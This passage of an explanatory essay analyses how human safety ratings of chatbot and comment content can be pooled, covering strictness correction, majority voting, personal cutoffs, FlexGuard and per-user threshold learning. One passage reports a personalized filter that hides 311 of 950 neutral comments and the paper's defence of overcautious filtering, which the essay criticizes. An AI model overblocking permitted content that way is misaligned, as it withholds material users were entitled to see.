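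This division of labor might not have the intended effect. Leaving sexism to the crowd as a whole would make the threshold more lenient, because experts cited bias about gender or sexuality in 11.5% of conversations, compared with 2.8% for the crowd. A developer who wants to draw on the experience of people harmed by sexism has to choose those people deliberately.

### Correcting for strictness and pooling the results

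Researchers can use a many-facet model to adjust for each rater's strictness before combining the ratings, so that a response doesn't get a worse score just because a strict rater judged it.

Subtracting each rater's strictness is a good way to estimate severity, but it can also discard raters' values. Suppose some raters flag more sexual remarks because they have experienced harassment and think missing a case is very serious. The model subtracts their strictness just as it would if they had misread the instructions.

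The corrected scores also don't show where "unsafe" begins. Researchers could put the line at the raters' average threshold, but a single extreme rater can move that average a long way. With thresholds of 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the average is 3.17, which flags D and E from the first example, whose severities are 4 and 5. If the strictest rater's threshold falls to −5.5, the average drops to 0.83 and all five responses are flagged. Raters who knew this could exaggerate their strictness to get more responses flagged.

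### Letting the majority decide

Majority voting resists this kind of exaggeration. If raters rank responses by harm in the same order and make no random errors, the majority's label matches the median rater's, who has as many stricter colleagues as more lenient ones.

To prove this, take an odd number of raters, $K$, and arrange them from the lowest threshold to the highest. Call the middle threshold $t_m$. If a response's severity is above $t_m$, the median rater flags it, and so does everyone with a lower threshold. They number at least $(K+1)/2$, which is a majority. If the severity is at or below $t_m$, the median rater passes the response, and so does everyone with a higher threshold, which is again a majority. With the same three thresholds, the vote on A to E looks like this:

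| Response | Severity | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| B | 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| C | 3 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| D | 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| E | 5 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The majority flags D and E, the same responses that the rater with a threshold of 3.5 flags. The strictest rater could lower their threshold to −5.5 without changing any result. With an even number of raters, votes tie on responses between the two middle thresholds, so the developer needs a rule for breaking ties.

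*A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions* (List, 2003) proves a more general result. Suppose people can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it, a condition List calls unidimensional alignment. Majority votes on the statements are then consistent with one another, and with an odd number of people they match the judgments of the person in the middle. Raters lined up by strictness meet this condition if their sets of flagged responses are nested. Nesting is a weaker requirement than a shared ordering, and researchers can check it by looking for pairs of raters who each flag a response the other does not.

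Without alignment, majority votes can contradict one another, as *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) explains. Safety labels are open to this problem when they combine several criteria. Under the rule that *GRASP* and Movva and colleagues use for DICES, a conversation is unsafe if it fails any one of five criteria. Here are three invented raters and two of the criteria:

| Rater | Harmful content | Unfair bias | Overall |
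|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| 2 | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe |
| Majority | safe | safe | unsafe |

Most raters find nothing wrong on either criterion, but most call the conversation unsafe overall. A developer who counts votes on each criterion will pass the conversation, while one who counts votes on the overall label will block it.

Majority rule is usually criticized for hiding minority views. Parrish, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that majority-vote labels obscure systematic disagreements between raters that follow social and demographic lines. The median-rater result shows how this happens, since only the median rater's threshold decides the label, and which rater is the median depends on who is in the pool.

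In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. According to Wang and colleagues, 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters and 59% of Asian raters called the conversation unsafe, but only 44% of White raters did. Under majority rule, a pool with equal numbers from these four groups would flag the conversation, but a pool of only White raters would not. Majority rule gives each rater an equal say, but it doesn't determine who the raters should be or whether the people a remark targets should count for more.

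### Giving each user their own line

If people's thresholds differ, a developer could let each person choose one. A shared model would score every item for harm, and each user or community would set a cutoff on that score. Supporters want to respect people's own sensitivities instead of imposing an average. Communities may also need different cutoffs because raters from different cultures can give the same dialogues different safety labels, as Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) point out in *DiaSafety-CC*.

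An early test seemed to show a big benefit from personal tuning. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and said whether they would want to see each one. The researchers reported that personal tuning raised accuracy by 86% on average.

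They tuned only each person's cutoff for hiding a comment, without retraining the classifier. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, came from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The filter matched people's wishes 37% of the time with one cutoff for everyone and 68% of the time with personal cutoffs. That is a gain of 31 percentage points, and the "86%" is this gain relative to the single-cutoff result.

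The starting accuracy was low because the researchers chose the cutoff that maximized F1, a score that combines precision (the share of hidden comments that people wanted hidden) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter hid). The best shared cutoffs were between 0.18 and 0.49, and cutoffs in that range hid between 65% and 91% of the comments. Precision was only 35%, so the filter was wrong about 65 of every 100 comments it hid. Hiding nothing would have corrected those 65 mistakes and introduced 35 new ones, which would have raised accuracy to about 57% to 64%. Compared with no filter, personal tuning gained roughly 4 to 11 points.

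Even that result may overstate the filter's accuracy, because the researchers apparently chose each person's cutoff using the same 20 comments they tested it on. They also gave people who wanted to hide nothing the highest possible cutoff, so the filter was nearly certain to be right for them.

Tuning by demographic group helped much less. Grouping people by age worked best, raising accuracy from 37% to 44%, while grouping them by politics or LGBTQ+ identity didn't improve it. Members of these groups evidently don't share a threshold, so one threshold per group would be a poor substitute for one per person.

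These results come from a classifier that reacted strongly to swearing. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every participant who saw the comment rated it not at all toxic. Its scores correlated with participants' ratings at only 0.39. The idea of tuning a cutoff has outlasted the classifier, but the 86% figure doesn't show how much tuning would help a classifier with better scores.

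### FlexGuard's adjustable cutoff

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots. Its language model scores prompts and responses for risk from 0 to 100, so a developer can change the strictness by moving a cutoff instead of retraining the model. The preset cutoffs are 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose.

To test the model, the researchers built FlexBench, a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses that human annotators sorted into five levels of severity with help from a language model. Under strict moderation, only the lowest level counts as safe. Moderate moderation also allows the second level, and loose moderation allows the third. Here are the F1 scores for responses, where 100 is perfect:

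| Moderator | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with instructions for each line | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, with fitted cutoffs | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard, with preset cutoffs | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, with fitted cutoffs | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

FlexGuard with fitted cutoffs averages 2.9 points more than GPT-5 on responses. Its lead is larger on prompts, where it averages 81.8 and the best competitor averages 77.3. Fitting the cutoffs requires some examples that people have already labeled at the chosen strictness, so someone still has to decide what counts as unsafe.

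FlexBench can't show whether a single score suits communities with different ideas of harm. Its three cutoffs all apply to the same severity scale, so they share one ranking of responses by design. But the researchers' example of why platforms need flexibility involves a difference over one topic. X allows consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. Raising a single cutoff high enough to allow adult content would also allow violent content with the same score. However, FlexGuard predicts a category of harm as well as a score, so a developer could set a separate cutoff for each category.

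The score also depends on an older threshold. Another language model scored the training examples, and Ding and colleagues then rescaled the scores to 0–40 for examples already labeled "safe" and 40–100 for those already labeled "unsafe". A "safe" example that first scored 90 ended up at 36, and an "unsafe" example that first scored 10 ended up at 46. The adjustment increased agreement with human annotators by about two percentage points, so it probably corrected some mistakes. But it also means that the earlier labelers' threshold affects the order of examples near it, and moving the cutoff later can't undo that.

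### Learning a line from each user's choices

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, published in May 2026, describes a system that learns each user's thresholds from the comments they flag. A new user starts with the population's median thresholds for ten aspects of a comment, such as insult and violence. If the threshold for insult is 0.6 and the user flags a comment that scores 0.2 for insult, the threshold drops by about 30% of the gap, to 0.48. Later flags move it by smaller steps. Several language-model agents then judge new comments using these thresholds.

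The researchers tested the system on 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, sampled in roughly equal numbers from five bands of strictness, from very strict (an average of −1.32 logits) to very lenient (1.28). A universal filter had an average F1 of 61.8 across hateful and neutral comments, a single agent with personal profiles had 74.5, and the full system had 81.5. The "32% improvement in accuracy" in the paper's summary is the relative rise in F1 from 61.8 to 81.5.

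Sampling this way includes many people at the extremes, whom a universal filter serves worst, so the gain for ordinary users may be smaller. The main test also appears to include the judgments the researchers used to build the profiles. Each annotator made 10 to 25 judgments, and the test used an average of 17 per annotator, which is about all of them.

A further experiment did hold out some judgments for testing. Both personalized versions beat the universal filter after only two judgments from each user. Two judgments can't reveal much about anyone's thresholds, so part of the advantage probably came from a weak universal filter, though the paper presents the result as good news for new users.

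The system also tends to hide too much rather than too little. It missed only 2 of the 752 comments that annotators considered hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 that they considered neutral. The paper defends this by arguing that exposure to harmful content usually hurts people more than overcautious filtering does. That may be true of many users, but a lenient user might disagree, and a filter meant to follow each user's threshold shouldn't make that choice for them.

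The main objection to personal thresholds is that they shift work onto people already exhausted by abuse. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* raises this objection itself and proposes two remedies. The platform would keep enforcing basic standards against severe content, and users could subscribe to profiles maintained by trusted organizations. Both are sensible, but the platform would still have to choose a threshold for severe content, and the organizations would have to choose thresholds for their subscribers.

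People sometimes want their threshold to apply to others too. In 70% of the cases where participants in Kumar and colleagues' study didn't want to see a comment, they also thought it shouldn't be online at all. A personal filter would hide the comment from them but leave it up for everyone else. This problem is more serious for AI responses, because the user may not be the person at risk. Someone who wants instructions for a bomb would choose the most lenient setting, so personal thresholds make sense only where the harm falls mainly on the user.

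### What fails when orderings differ

A written policy still works when raters disagree about which response is worse, because the policy itself ranks the harms. People who disagree with the policy will then object to its ranking as well as its strictness, so making it stricter or more lenient won't satisfy them.

Statistical correction does not reconcile such raters. It can adjust for how strict each rater is, but it treats their remaining disagreement as error, so the pooled ranking may be one that none of them accepts.

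Majority voting still gives every response a label, but the labels may no longer match any rater's. Majority comparisons can fail even more plainly. Suppose response F explains how to commit fraud, G insults a religious group and H gives risky medical advice, and three raters rank them as follows:

| Rater | Most harmful | Middle | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | G | H |
| 2 | G | H | F |
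| 3 | H | F | G |

Raters 1 and 3 think F is worse than G, raters 1 and 2 think G is worse than H, and raters 2 and 3 think H is worse than F. The majority's comparisons form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, so they give no ranking on which to place a threshold. If three raters ranked three responses at random, this would happen one time in 18, and raters who mostly agree will produce it less often.

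A developer might not notice the cycle. In these nine comparisons, raters judge each response more harmful three times out of six, so a Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same severity, although every rater thinks they differ. Safety labels wouldn't reveal the cycle either. If each rater flags only the response they consider worst, all three pass by two votes to one, and if each flags the worst two, the majority flags all three.

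Personal cutoffs on a shared score fail for anyone who disagrees with the score's ordering. Rater R from the first example calls only C safe. On P's scale, the cutoff with the highest F1 for R flags all five responses, including C. Something similar may have happened in Kumar and colleagues' survey, where the best cutoff for 21.6% of participants was 0, which hides every comment. Some of these participants may have been very strict, but others may have wanted to hide comments that Perspective scored low and keep ones it scored high.

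Fewer problems arise if raters agree on which responses are more harmful within each topic and differ only in how strict they are on each topic. A majority vote on self-harm responses then follows the rater with the median strictness on self-harm, who may not be the median rater on insults. Personal thresholds also work if each user sets one for each topic.

A user like R needs a personal cutoff and also a personal score, which is a prediction of how harmful R would find each response. In Li and colleagues' test on PluriHarms, such predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100, which is the distance between FlexGuard's preset cutoffs for strict and moderate moderation.
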